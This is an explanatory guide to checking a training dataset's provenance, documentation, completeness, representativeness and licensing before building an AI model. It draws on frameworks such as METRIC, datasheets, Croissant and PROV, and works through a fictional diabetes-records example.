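# Checking a dataset's provenance, completeness and representativeness before training an AI system

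## What the checks are for and what they measure against

A machine-learning model is a program that works out its own rules from a dataset of examples. It can learn only the patterns in that dataset, including patterns that come from mistakes in collecting it. Many teams do not collect the examples themselves but download a public file, buy one from a supplier or reuse records that a hospital or a bank made for its own purposes. They have to decide whether the data are good enough before they spend money on training, so they check the dataset's provenance (where it came from, who collected it, when and how, and what anyone did to it afterwards), its completeness and its representativeness (how closely its make-up matches the people or situations the model will serve).

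The simplest datasets are tables. Each row is a record of one person, object or event, and each column holds one kind of fact, such as age or the result of a blood test. One column usually holds the label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. Before training, the team splits the records into training data, which the model learns from, and test data, which the team keeps back to measure how often the model is right about records that played no part in training. For medical data, Garasto recommends in *Creating and Evaluating datasets in AI* that all of a patient's records go to the same side of the split. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the model recognises patients it has already learned from.

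A team that is thinking of adopting someone else's dataset needs answers to six questions.

- Where did the data come from, and may the team use them?
- Are the records authentic, or did someone make them up or generate them by computer? Researchers have raised this doubt about stroke and diabetes datasets on the data-sharing site Kaggle.
- Are the values and labels accurate? The Australian government's *Data quality checklist* lists some errors that anyone can spot, such as an age outside the human range or an Australian postcode without four digits.
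- How much is missing, and do the gaps follow a pattern, for instance because one region never sent its data?
- Whom do the data over- or under-represent?
- What metadata come with the file? Metadata are information about a dataset, such as collection dates, methods, licence and the meaning of each column. Without them nobody can tell what "status 04" stands for.

Each later check returns to the following fictional example. A data supplier offers a team 20,000 patient records with 12 columns. Of these patients, 15,000 live in urban areas and 5,000 in rural ones. The label, "developed type 2 diabetes within five years", is positive for 1,600 patients (8%). The team wants to train a model that predicts this outcome in a region whose population is 60% urban and 40% rural.

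### Good or bad for what?

Even the questions that seem answerable from the file alone depend on what the model is for. A computer can count empty cells without any knowledge of diabetes, but whether the count is too high depends on which cells the model needs. So the team first has to write down an intended use, a statement of what the model will decide, for whom and under what conditions. For the diabetes model, the intended use might be to estimate each adult's risk of type 2 diabetes over the next five years, so that clinics in the region can decide whom to invite for a blood test. The statement also defines the target population, which is the people, objects or situations on which the trained model will run.

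The idea that data quality depends on the intended use is older than modern AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how Wang and Strong asked people who use data, rather than people who design databases, what quality meant to them, and in 1996 sorted the answers into fifteen dimensions. Many of these, such as relevance and timeliness, only have meaning for a particular user and task. The phrase "fitness for use" caught on. The international standard ISO 5259, quoted in *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), likewise defines data quality by whether the data meet an organisation's requirements in a specific context. *The Data Hospital* (2026), a design for a tool that helps researchers assess their data, separates what anyone can observe about a dataset from its fitness for a stated purpose, and rules out a universal fitness score.

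For example, the same diabetes file suits one buyer better than another. A chain of city clinics that wants to rank its own patients by risk can set the rural records aside and still have 15,000 patients who resemble its own in place of residence. The regional team is worse off, because two in five of the people its model will serve live in rural areas, compared with one in four of the patients in the file.

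The same is true of properties that sound good or bad in themselves. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, point out that very clean measurements can be a drawback. If the training data come from careful laboratory work and the clinic's own readings are much noisier, the model will not have been trained on the kinds of errors it will encounter in use. They also note that deliberately over-representing a rare outcome can help. If the supplier had picked the 20,000 records so that half were diabetes cases, the file might be better for training a model to tell cases from non-cases, but it would badly mislead anyone estimating how many people in the region will fall ill.

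This problem is common with medical records. Hospitals create them to treat patients and claim payment, but *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* notes that researchers and AI developers increasingly reuse them for other purposes. A column that was complete enough for billing may have too many gaps for prediction.

The target can also be a set of situations rather than a population of people. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, more than half of them in automotive and other safety-critical work. In that work, representativeness meant covering the situations in which the system must behave safely.

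### Why a good model score does not show that the data are good

*Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, January 2026), a paper on medical data, argues against taking a trained model's high score on the test data as proof that the data were fine. The paper describes this as common practice.

The test data usually come from the same file as the training data, so they can contain the same errors. Suppose that 100 rural patients in the diabetes file developed the disease, but no clinic retested them, so their label is "no". A random split that keeps a fifth of the records for testing will put about 80 of these patients in the training data and about 20 in the test data. The model learns to predict a low risk for patients like these, and those predictions count as correct in the test. A better model that predicted a high risk for them would score lower on these records.

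The test data also share the file's mix of patients. Suppose the model is right about 90% of urban patients and 70% of rural ones. On test data that are three-quarters urban, it scores 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 = 85%. In the region, which is 60% urban, it would score 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82%. Neither total, nor the small gap of three points between them, shows that the model is wrong about three in ten rural patients.

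Even a test without these faults would leave the cause of the score unclear. According to Becker and colleagues, the score also depends on the model's architecture, its settings, the training procedure and the methods used to stop it memorising the training records. A poor score may therefore come from a badly tuned model trained on sound data. Better data can also lower the score. If the regional team added records from several thousand varied rural patients, the task would become harder and the average score might drop, even though the model became more useful to the clinics.

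Models can still help to check data. One automotive engineer whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed trains a first model, runs it over all the data and treats an unusually large error as a sign that a human labelled that sequence wrongly. This method can find mistakes across far more data than people could review by hand. But the model learned from the same kind of labels, so a mistake that runs through all of them will not produce an unusually large error.

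Testing on data from a different source would be a stronger reply to Becker and colleagues. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development, suggests a different clinical trial or health-care system as a source of independent test data. If a diabetes model did well on a fresh sample from the region, with carefully verified labels, few people would care much about flaws in the training file, and that seems reasonable. But such a sample is expensive, the result arrives only after the team has paid for the training, and the team still can't tell from a bad result whether the data or the model is at fault. The objection to the shortcut is strongest in the ordinary case, where the team has one file and splits it into training and test sets.

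### The METRIC framework and Metric Hub

The alternative is to measure the data directly, and the METRIC framework is an attempt to list what there is to measure. Schwabe and colleagues built it from a systematic review of 62 studies, which used 383 different terms for aspects of data quality. Their 2024 version had 15 main dimensions, many with subdimensions. Becker and colleagues, an overlapping group, have since reorganized these into a single level of 26 dimensions, grouped in five clusters.

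| Cluster | What it covers | A question for the diabetes file |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Errors by devices and people, wrong labels, missing values, credibility of the source | Did all clinics use the same blood test? |
| Timeliness | Age of the data and whether anyone has kept them up to date | Have the criteria for diagnosing diabetes changed since? |
| Representativeness | Variety, size, level of detail, balance between outcomes | Are there enough rural patients who developed diabetes? |
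| Informativeness | Clarity, duplicates, usefulness of each column, what the gaps reveal | Does an empty cell mean that a doctor saw no need for a test? |
| Consistency | Format, contradictions, differences between parts of the data | Does any diagnosis date fall before the patient's birth? |

Schwabe and colleagues judge that representativeness, human error, the usefulness of the columns and statistical consistency between parts of the data matter most. Nobody has yet measured how much harm each kind of defect does across different models.

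The framework lists what to check but not how to measure it, which Metric Hub, a website and library, is meant to address. A group of 20 researchers collected 60 metrics for the 14 dimensions that can mostly be measured with numbers. The other 12 depend more on judgement. Each metric has a one-page card with its definition, range and known pitfalls. Computing all 60 would waste effort, so each of the 14 dimensions has a decision tree for choosing among them. The tree for wrong labels starts with how many people labelled the data. If there were two, it leads to Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. If there were more, it leads to the related Fleiss' kappa, and if there was only one, no metric can be computed. The tree for accuracy depends on whether a more trusted measurement exists. If there is none, and no blank sample to calibrate against, it leads to entropy,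 a measure of disorder that can serve as an imperfect substitute for noise.

Becker and colleagues tried this on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings from 18,885 patients. The trees led to 16 metrics. One of them, the range of patients' ages, was 298 years because the dataset's makers had set the age of everyone over 99 to 300 to protect their privacy. This is harmless if a project ignores age, but it can seriously mislead a model that takes age as a number. They got no result for wrong labels because most of the recordings had a single annotator.

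They also drew a subset of 4,000 men and 1,000 women to test whether the metrics would change. The Hill number for sex, calculated here as one divided by the sum of the squared shares, fell from 2.00, the value for two equal groups, to 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47. The metric detected the imbalance, but it measures evenness, which may not be what a project needs. A diabetes dataset that was half urban and half rural would score a perfect 2.00 and still not match a region that is 60% urban, so the authors' advice to use the target population as the reference for variety makes sense.

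They acknowledge that there are not yet any agreed thresholds for a good or bad result, and they think fixed thresholds that hold across all uses are unlikely.

### Pass marks and the four outcomes

The team therefore has to set the thresholds itself, and should do so before anyone opens the file. Once people know that 12% of a column is missing, and have a deadline and perhaps a signed contract with the supplier, a 15% limit starts to look sensible. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often reuses measurements that others made. EPA (2006) defines acceptance criteria as specifications for judging whether existing data can support a project's intended use, and the agency's policy is to develop them during planning. *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft for medicine factories from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, has a similar rule for testing finished models. Experts must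 document and approve both the intended use and the acceptance criteria before the test starts, and the criteria can differ between subgroups. The draft was still under development in mid-2026, when the European Medicines Agency arranged a workshop to gather expert input, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* news page.

Deciding where the thresholds should come from is harder. Under the PIC/S draft, the model should do at least as well as the process it replaces. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* describes how the operators of Cosmos, a database that pools patient records from many health-care organisations, set a threshold for each metric. They draw on the completeness they expect accurate conclusions to need, the judgement of clinicians and data scientists, and published figures. FDA considers how much weight the model's output carries in a decision and how bad a wrong decision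 would be, and wants stricter criteria where both are high. A diabetes model that only prompts an invitation to a blood test can use weaker data than one that decides, without a doctor, who gets treatment.

Pass marks set in advance can turn out to be wrong. EPA's *Quality Assurance Project Plan Guidance* (2025) lists loosening the criteria among the possible responses to a failed assessment, along with collecting more data or looking for another source. But under the guidance, the plan should record who has the authority to make that choice. This seems a reasonable compromise, since it lets the team correct a bad threshold and leaves a record when they do.

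After the checks, the team has four options. It can adopt the dataset as it is, or adopt it for a narrower use. For the diabetes file, the narrower use might be a model for urban patients only. The team then has to rewrite the intended use so that the restriction isn't forgotten when a rural clinic later asks for the software. The third option is to repair the dataset, by correcting labels, recovering missing values or obtaining more rural records, and then run the failed checks again. In Cosmos, for example, an organisation fixes its own data when they miss a threshold, and researchers get access to its records only after they pass. The fourth option is to reject the dataset. EPA uses similar categories, in which reviewers accept, reject or qualify data, and it allows use with caveats.

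Rejecting a dataset early saves work, so it makes sense to start with the checks that require only reading and leave until later those that need a clinician to go through patients' charts.

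## Reading the documentation that comes with a dataset

The first check is to read the supplier's documentation, which takes a few hours. The team should ask for at least the following metadata.

| What to ask for | What the team can check with it |
|---|---|
| Who collected the data, and who paid | Whether the collector had access to such records, and a motive to favour some result |
| When | Whether the dates in the file fall within the stated period, and whether medical practice has changed since |
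| Where | Whether the clinics resemble those that will use the model |
| The instrument or questionnaire | Whether a value means the same thing at every clinic, for instance blood sugar before or after a meal |
| Who was eligible | Which patients could never have entered the file |
| The rules for assigning labels | Whether the label records the outcome that the model is meant to predict |
| What the supplier removed or altered | Whether a very clean column reflects careful measurement or deleted outliers |
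| Version history | Whether this is the file that earlier studies used, and whether anyone has corrected known errors |

The team can check some of these answers against the file. If the supplier gives the collection period as 2015 to 2022 but some visits date from 2012, either the description or the file is wrong. Eligibility rules are harder to check because the patients they excluded have no rows. Unless a column counts visits, the 20,000 diabetes records don't show whether the supplier left out people who came to a clinic only once. The team has to learn that from the documentation or from someone at the clinics who remembers.

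### Datasheets for datasets

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, giving its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset makers do the same by answering a set list of questions. Gebru and colleagues revised the list over roughly two years, and the final version, published in 2021, has seven groups of questions.

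- **Motivation:** why the dataset exists, who made it and who funded it.
- **Composition:** what each record represents, whether the records are a sample of something larger, what is missing, and whether anyone could identify the people in it.
- **Collection process:** how the makers obtained the data, with what instruments, over what period and with whose consent.
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the makers changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
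- **Uses:** what people have done with the dataset, and what they should not do with it.
- **Distribution:** who may have it, and under what licence and restrictions.
- **Maintenance:** who corrects errors, how users hear about corrections, and what happens to old versions.

Gebru and colleagues tested the questions on two existing datasets and with product teams at two large technology companies, then reworded many of the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. On the advice of lawyers, they also dropped the questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead, since a dataset's makers often can't give a legal opinion.

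A supplier can answer even good questions at length without disclosing much. One question in the composition group is "Is any information missing from individual instances?", and the makers should explain why it is missing. For a file of patient records, an evasive answer would be that some fields may be incomplete, as is normal with clinical data. A good answer would be that smoking status is empty for every patient from three named clinics because their software had no such field before 2018.

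Good documentation also states whether the dataset is a sample and, if so, of what. "All adults who visited one of these 14 clinics at least twice between 2015 and 2017, except at two clinics that declined to take part" tells the team who should be in the data and who will be missing, whereas "a broad and diverse range of patients" could describe almost any medical file. Gebru and colleagues also include a question about whether there are tasks for which people should not use the dataset. A supplier who warns against using the file for anyone under 18 has answered that question, but one who tells customers to judge suitability for themselves has not.

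Good answers in a dataset's documentation are specific enough to check, unlike a description such as "broad and diverse". If the documentation says that the records came from 14 clinics and that three of them lacked a smoking field, the team can call one of the clinics or count the empty cells for those three.

"Unknown" can also be a good answer in a datasheet. Gebru and colleagues gave it to several questions in their sample datasheet for a film review dataset that others had made. They advise dataset makers to answer what they can rather than abandon the datasheet.

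Several shorter or more specialised versions exist. Google's data cards are similar structured summaries, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, encourages uploaders to write a similar "dataset card". *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the general questions leave out too much for medical text. Its mandatory entries include the criteria for including and excluding patients, the definition of each label, and how often each field is empty. A buyer of tabular patient records needs the same information.

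### What software can verify

Dataset documentation is written for people, which makes it hard to search thousands of datasets or compare two automatically. *Croissant* (2024) introduced a community-built format for describing a dataset in a structured file that programs can read. The file lists the dataset's name, licence and creators, each data file and its size, and each column and its type (such as whole number, date or text). It can also mark which column is the label and which records are for testing.

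The responsible-AI extension adds the information a datasheet would cover. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes the extension's five purposes: recording a dataset's life cycle, its labelling, the part volunteers or crowds played in making it, its safety and fairness, and its compliance with regulations. The extension has fields for the collection period, the number of labels per record, the annotators' backgrounds, the handling of missing data, and known biases.

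How much of this a program can check depends on the field. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a folder of data and writes the Croissant file without sending anything to an outside site, which matters for patient records. The tool works out column names, types and row counts, and computes a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. It produced valid descriptions for 24 of 25 datasets from a 2025 machine-learning conference, and its column types matched those given by the datasets' makers in 97.9% of cases. When Al Attrach and colleagues deliberately removed a file or renamed a column, validation against the Croissant description caught the change.

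Software could confirm that the diabetes file has 20,000 rows and 12 columns and that it is exactly the file the supplier described, but not how the clinics chose the patients. Al Attrach and colleagues' tool takes information of this kind from the user and passes it through unchecked, so it would accept an invented collection method.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, developed provenance standards from the perspective of firms that acquire data from others. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas they cover: source, lineage (what has happened to the data over time), legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. The standards organisation OASIS (2025) set up a committee to develop the alliance's work into a formal standard. A first draft followed in May 2026, and OASIS's *Invitation to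 comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) set a deadline of 12 June for public comments.

| Format | What it records | What software can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers in seven groups | Very little, so a person has to read it |
| Croissant, core fields | Name, licence, creators, files, columns, types | That the files and columns match the description |
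| Croissant, responsible-AI fields | Collection, labelling, missing data, biases, limits | Mostly that an entry exists |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Source, lineage, rights, privacy, restrictions | That entries exist and have the right form |

The Alliance's eight areas suit a purchasing or legal department. None specifically covers missing values or label accuracy, so a team training models would also need a datasheet or the Croissant extension.

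### How complete the documentation usually is

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) examined 25 of the most popular datasets on each of Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI repository. They checked each dataset's download page for every item on a list drawn largely from datasheets. The audit first appeared in 2023, so it describes an earlier state of these sites.

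Very few of the 100 datasets' pages covered more than half of the items. The pages were good at explaining what people could do with the data, and 95% described earlier uses, but just two named a use to avoid. Only 53% described how the makers had collected the data, 39% described the sampling, cleaning or labelling, and 19% gave the collection period.

Every OpenML dataset and 88% of those on UCI came with information about missing values, compared with 12% on Kaggle and none on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute differences like these to the sites' forms, because uploaders tend to supply an item when the site has a place for it.

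A newer study, *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), looks at papers rather than download pages. It collected 602 papers that introduce datasets, mostly datasets with many downloads on Hugging Face. An AI model filled in the 30 Croissant fields from each paper, and 22 people checked its work on 102 of the papers. The average paper covered 19.2 fields. The shares below are for a few of the fields that matter most to a buyer.

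| Field | Papers checked by people (102) | Papers read only by AI (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Collection method | 100% | 99% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Collection period | 26% | 21% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |
| Handling of missing data | 13% | 5% |
| Method of filling gaps | 4% | 2% |

Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. Readers usually look for a licence on the download page, though the one listed there may be wrong. Many of the datasets consist of text or images, for which "missing data" often has no clear meaning. But every dataset has a collection period, and three-quarters of the papers that people checked did not give it.

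The figures may also be better than those for datasets in general. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a study of where language datasets come from, found that datasets with a paper tend to have more consistent documentation, and that their share of the datasets on Hugging Face has declined as companies and individuals upload more.

Information about datasets also gets lost when developers publish the models they have trained. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined roughly 98,000 automatically generated inventories of what went into models on the Hugging Face site. Only 39% of the inventories contained any information about datasets, though 65% did among models that cited a paper.

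### Whether documentation changes what developers do

Rondina and colleagues' comparison of sites suggests that a well-designed form changes what dataset makers write. Gebru and colleagues saw something similar in trials with product teams, who were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these came up at the relevant stage of the work than when they were in a separate section.

The evidence that documentation changes what readers do is weaker. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes a trial in which the company's dataset developers and researchers applied the standards to several common types of dataset. IBM says that it reviewed and cleared data faster, but it gives no figure. It also changed its technology and processes during the same period, and it had helped to write the standards. After the trial, IBM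 advised the Alliance to stop asking whether data were anonymised, which requires legal knowledge, and to ask instead which tool the supplier had used to protect privacy. Gebru and colleagues had learned the same lesson from their lawyers.

*Geospatial Metadata Improves Discoverability by Connecting Datasets Across Scientific Disciplines* (2026) counted how many of 13 basic metadata fields depositors had left empty, and found that datasets with more empty fields had fewer citations. This is partly because nearly all of the citations went to a paper about the dataset, and a dataset without a paper has few chances to be cited. Among the few citations that pointed directly to a dataset, the correlation was still −0.26. But a research group that fills in forms carefully probably collects data carefully too, so other researchers may be responding to the quality of the data rather than the documentation.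 Neither study shows that developers who read a datasheet choose differently from those who don't.

Documentation helps only readers who know what to look for, and health-AI courses seldom advertise that they teach this. In *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education*, Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues (2026) searched for US university programmes on AI in health between April and July 2026 and found 36 that qualified, at 21 universities. Two investigators independently coded the topics described in each programme's public materials. Ethics appeared in 29 programmes (80.6%). The paper's definition of data provenance is broad and includes who is absent from the data and how clinical routine shapes the record. Even so, data provenance appeared in only 8 programmes (22.2%, 95% confidence interval 11.7% to 38.1%) and in none of the seven master's degrees.

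The sample was not random, and web pages don't reliably show what is taught in class. Giancotti and colleagues argue that marketing tends to exaggerate, so the true gaps are probably larger. That seems right for ethics, which universities like to advertise. But they have little reason to advertise provenance, so a lecturer could spend two weeks on it without it appearing on the website.

### Self-reporting and blank fields

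The people who write a datasheet usually made the data or want to sell them, and nobody has to check their answers. Compulsory documentation can become form-filling. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires the responsible-AI metadata with every dataset submitted in 2026, and an author in a hurry can meet such a requirement with a few bland sentences. The Data & Trust Alliance has a web page, which Podnar (2025) shared with the OASIS committee, where a supplier enters the details and downloads a file in the standard format. This saves time, but it doesn't stop a supplier from entering false details.

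Some documentation fields can be filled in automatically. Most Hugging Face datasets have an entry for the uploader's region, but *AtlasNLP* concludes from the pattern of entries that they reflect default account settings rather than where the data came from. Anyone who used this nearly complete field to judge geographic coverage would be misled.

AI systems that draft documentation add to the problem. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted dataset makers to think about what they were doing. Arda and colleagues are more favourable, and intend the drafts for authors to inspect and correct. Their annotators flagged a fault in 16.6% of their ratings of such drafts. Most of the faults were incomplete answers or facts in the wrong field, and about one in ten was invented information. Newer models may do better, but no model can recover an eligibility rule that nobody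 wrote down, and a plausible invented rule leaves the team worse off than a blank field would.

A supplier who knows a dataset's eligibility rules can state them in a sentence or two, so a blank field in the datasheet may mean that the supplier doesn't know them or prefers not to share them. Either would worry a buyer. But it may also mean that nobody asked. In Rondina and colleagues' audit, the lack of information about missing values on Hugging Face probably had more to do with the site's form than with the 25 datasets. A blank is therefore weak evidence until the team has checked the accompanying paper and asked the supplier directly. If the information is still missing after that, the supplier either doesn't know or won't say, and the team can reasonably count that against the dataset.

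Documentation is more useful for ruling datasets out than for approving them. Even a full and specific datasheet needs to be checked against the records, but if the supplier can't explain how the labels were produced, the team already has a reason to reject the dataset.

### Two gaps in the diabetes datasheet

The supplier's datasheet for the diabetes file describes all 12 columns but omits the eligibility criteria and the method for determining whether a patient had developed diabetes. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, covers both. The team sends the supplier seven questions.

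1. Which clinics supplied records, and which of their patients did you leave out?
2. Did a patient need a minimum number of visits, or a blood test, to enter the file?
3. Did you exclude people who already had diabetes at the start, and how did you identify them?
4. What did you do with patients who died or moved away before the five years were over?
5. What counted as developing diabetes: a test result above a certain level, a diagnosis code, a prescription, or the patient's own report?
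6. Did every patient have a test during the five years, or only those whom a doctor suspected of having the disease?
7. Does "no" mean that a test ruled out diabetes, or only that the record contains no diagnosis?

The answer to the third question could change the meaning of the whole file. Suppose that 400 of the 1,600 positive patients already had diabetes when their records began. Only 1,200 of the remaining 19,600 people would then have developed it, which is 6.1% rather than 8%. The model could also score well by recognising the 400 from their high blood sugar at the first visit, which would not help the clinics because they want to find people before they fall ill.

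The fourth matters because a supplier may keep only patients with five full years of records. This makes the table tidy but removes everyone who died during those years, who are likely to be older and sicker than the rest. The clinics will still have to decide whether to invite older, sicker patients for a test.

The questions about the outcome matter even more, because the model learns to predict whatever the label records. Imanov and colleagues point out that many labels in clinical data are substitutes, such as billing codes that stand in for a disease. For example, 100 of 1,000 urban patients and 100 of 1,000 rural patients might develop diabetes. If urban doctors diagnose 90 of them and rural doctors, who order fewer tests, diagnose 50, the file shows a rate of 9% in the city and 5% in the country. The model would learn this false difference, and the clinics would invite fewer rural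 patients for a blood test, although doctors already miss their diabetes more often.

Giancotti and colleagues describe a similar case in practice, an algorithm that helped guide care for millions of US patients and underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its designers had used the cost of a patient's care as the label, but unequal access to care made cost a poor measure of illness, even if the cost figures were accurate.

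The answers also determine what the team can do next. If the supplier says that a "yes" means a diagnosis code and that each doctor decided whether to test, the team could ask for the test results and rebuild the label, or narrow the intended use to places where doctors test nearly everyone at risk. If the supplier doesn't know, it may have obtained the records from another company, and the team will have to find out which one.

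## Verifying where the data came from and who may use it

In reply to the team's questions, the supplier writes that the diabetes records came from two hospital networks and that both networks agreed to their use in AI. This is more specific than the datasheet, but it is still only the supplier's claim. To confirm it, the team needs evidence that the supplier doesn't control, such as a reply from the hospitals or an original file to compare with the dataset.

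Confident statements about a dataset's origin can be wrong. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, a May 2026 report by a site that follows withdrawn research, describes papers that trained models on the same Kaggle table of stroke patients. Two papers attributed the data to clinics in Bangladesh, and others to clinical volunteers, a consulting firm's health records or "prestigious healthcare organizations". At most one of these accounts can be fully correct. Kaggle told the site that it relies on uploaders to report provenance. When critics questioned one paper built on Kaggle data, an author replied that 25 other articles had used the same dataset, but those teams may not have checked it any more than he did.

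### Tracing a dataset back to its source

The procedure has five steps.

1. Find the earliest publication of the data. Search for the title, unusual column names and phrases from the description. For photographs, a reverse image search finds other pages with the same picture.
2. Contact the collector named in that publication, at an address that doesn't come from the supplier. Ask how many records they released, when, to whom and on what terms. It is better not to mention the supplier's figures, because a busy data office may simply agree with them.
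3. Compare the file with the original, starting with the number of records, the columns, and the first and last dates.
4. List every copy and transformation in between, with the person or organisation that made it and the licence it carried.
5. Mark each link in the chain as confirmed, plausible or unknown. Confirmed means that someone independent of the supplier vouches for the link from their own records, or that the two files match. Plausible means that the link fits the known facts but all the evidence comes from the supplier or uploader. Anything else is unknown.

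The Pima Indians Diabetes Database, a public file that many beginners use for practice, is a good test of the procedure. According to *Medical-informed machine learning*, it contains 768 records of women aged 21 and above from a study by the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, and people have since raised ethical concerns about how the data were collected. The MaRDI portal's catalogue entry *diabetes* (2014) describes a 768-record copy on the site OpenML. It lists the institute as the original owner, Vincent Sigillito as the donor, and the UCI repository as the uploader's source. An entry on another host, mldata's *uci-20070111 diabetes* (2007), also has 768 records but lists the licence as "unknown (from Weka repository)". Yildirim put a preprocessed version, *Pima-Indians-Diabetes-Dataset* (2022), on OpenML under CC0, a declaration that the owner gives up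 all rights.

A team that wanted to use the 2022 version could confirm the later links in its provenance by comparing the rows with those in older copies. These entries alone make the link between the institute and the donor plausible but don't confirm it. Several catalogues repeat the donor's note, so together they count as one piece of evidence. The basis for the CC0 label is unknown. Yildirim could give up his rights in his own changes, but not anyone else's rights. The label may be correct, since works of the US government generally have no copyright in the United States, but the team can't tell from the label alone.

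The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Donation Policy* requires donors to have explicit permission to publish the data and, if they did not collect it themselves, the original collector's consent. If UCI enforces this, a recent copy there is better evidence of permission to publish than an upload to a repository without such a rule.

### Lineage records

Once a dataset's provenance chain has more than a few links, it helps to record it in a standard form. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published a model for this called PROV. *PROV-DM*, the full specification, describes a dataset's history in terms of entities, activities and agents.

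*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains three terms used to describe provenance. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a chart. An activity uses existing entities and generates new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. In the primer's example, Betty, a blogger, suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She looks up the chart's provenance record and finds that Derek, acting on behalf of a chart company, grouped a government dataset by region, using a list of regions, and then drew the chart from the result. Betty now knows where the error could have entered and whom to ask.

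For the diabetes file, a simple PROV record would contain these activities.

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First extraction | Patient records of network A | Extract A | Network A's data office |
| Second extraction | Patient records of network B | Extract B | Network B's data office |
| Merging and removing names | Extracts A and B | File of 20,000 records | The supplier |

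In PROV, every revision is a new entity. If the supplier later corrects 50 blood-sugar readings, the corrected file becomes a new entity linked to the old one, so the team can tell which version it trained its model on.

A lineage record also helps the team find gaps. If the hospitals' extracts contain a date of birth and the delivered file has only an age, some activity must have converted the date to an age, and the team can ask who did it and whether they used the patient's age at the first visit or the last. But a supplier can invent a PROV record as easily as a datasheet, so the team still has to mark each link as confirmed, plausible or unknown.

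### What checksums and signatures prove

Comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from each file's contents, is more exact than comparing row counts. With a modern cryptographic method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same checksum.

A digital signature links a file to the person or organisation that signed it. The signer uses software to compute the signature from the file and a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Version pinning means recording the exact release of a dataset and always loading that one rather than the latest.

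| Method | What a successful check shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file is identical to the one from which someone computed the code | Who made the file, and whether its contents are true |
| Digital signature | Someone with the signer's private key signed this exact file | Whether the signer was honest or well informed, and whether anyone stole the key |
| Version pinning | The team is using the release that it examined | Whether that release was any good |

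*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends all of the following.

- Keep a signed log of the data's origins and changes, to which people can add entries but not alter old ones.
- Compute checksums when downloading data, and discard anything that doesn't match. This matters most for datasets that are lists of web links, because the pages can change.
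- Sign the original version, and have whoever makes a revision sign the revision.
- Consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data are free of known compromised material.

A valid checksum and signature don't show that the data are true. A supplier who invented 20,000 patients could compute a checksum for the file and sign it, and both checks would succeed. The agencies similarly note that content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a photograph or video, give context but can't on their own establish whether the content is "true".

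The team should also get the checksum by a different route from the file, for example by telephone. A checksum sent in the same email as the file can reveal a damaged download, but someone who replaced the file on the way could have replaced the checksum too.

Harmless changes, such as saving the same table in another format, also change a file's checksum, so the team can't use checksums to link the two hospital extracts directly to the merged file. The team could instead ask the supplier to repeat the merge from extracts the hospitals have signed, then check whether this produces the same file.

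### How often the listed licence is wrong

A licence sets out what the owner of the data allows others to do with it. It may forbid commercial use, require users to credit the makers, or require anything adapted from the data to carry the same licence (a share-alike clause).

The best-known check on these labels is an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. They gathered every licence statement from the papers and hosting sites, then looked for one the makers had given to the data rather than the accompanying code. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest. They also went through about 500 papers to find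 where the text originally came from.

The published version of *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024) reports that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and gives error rates above 50%. In the detailed 2023 figures, the share without a licence was 72% on GitHub, 70% on Papers with Code and 69% on Hugging Face. Tracing the licences reduced this share to about 31%. The sites' labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 16% on Papers with Code and 27% on Hugging Face, often because uploaders had mistaken a code licence for a data licence.

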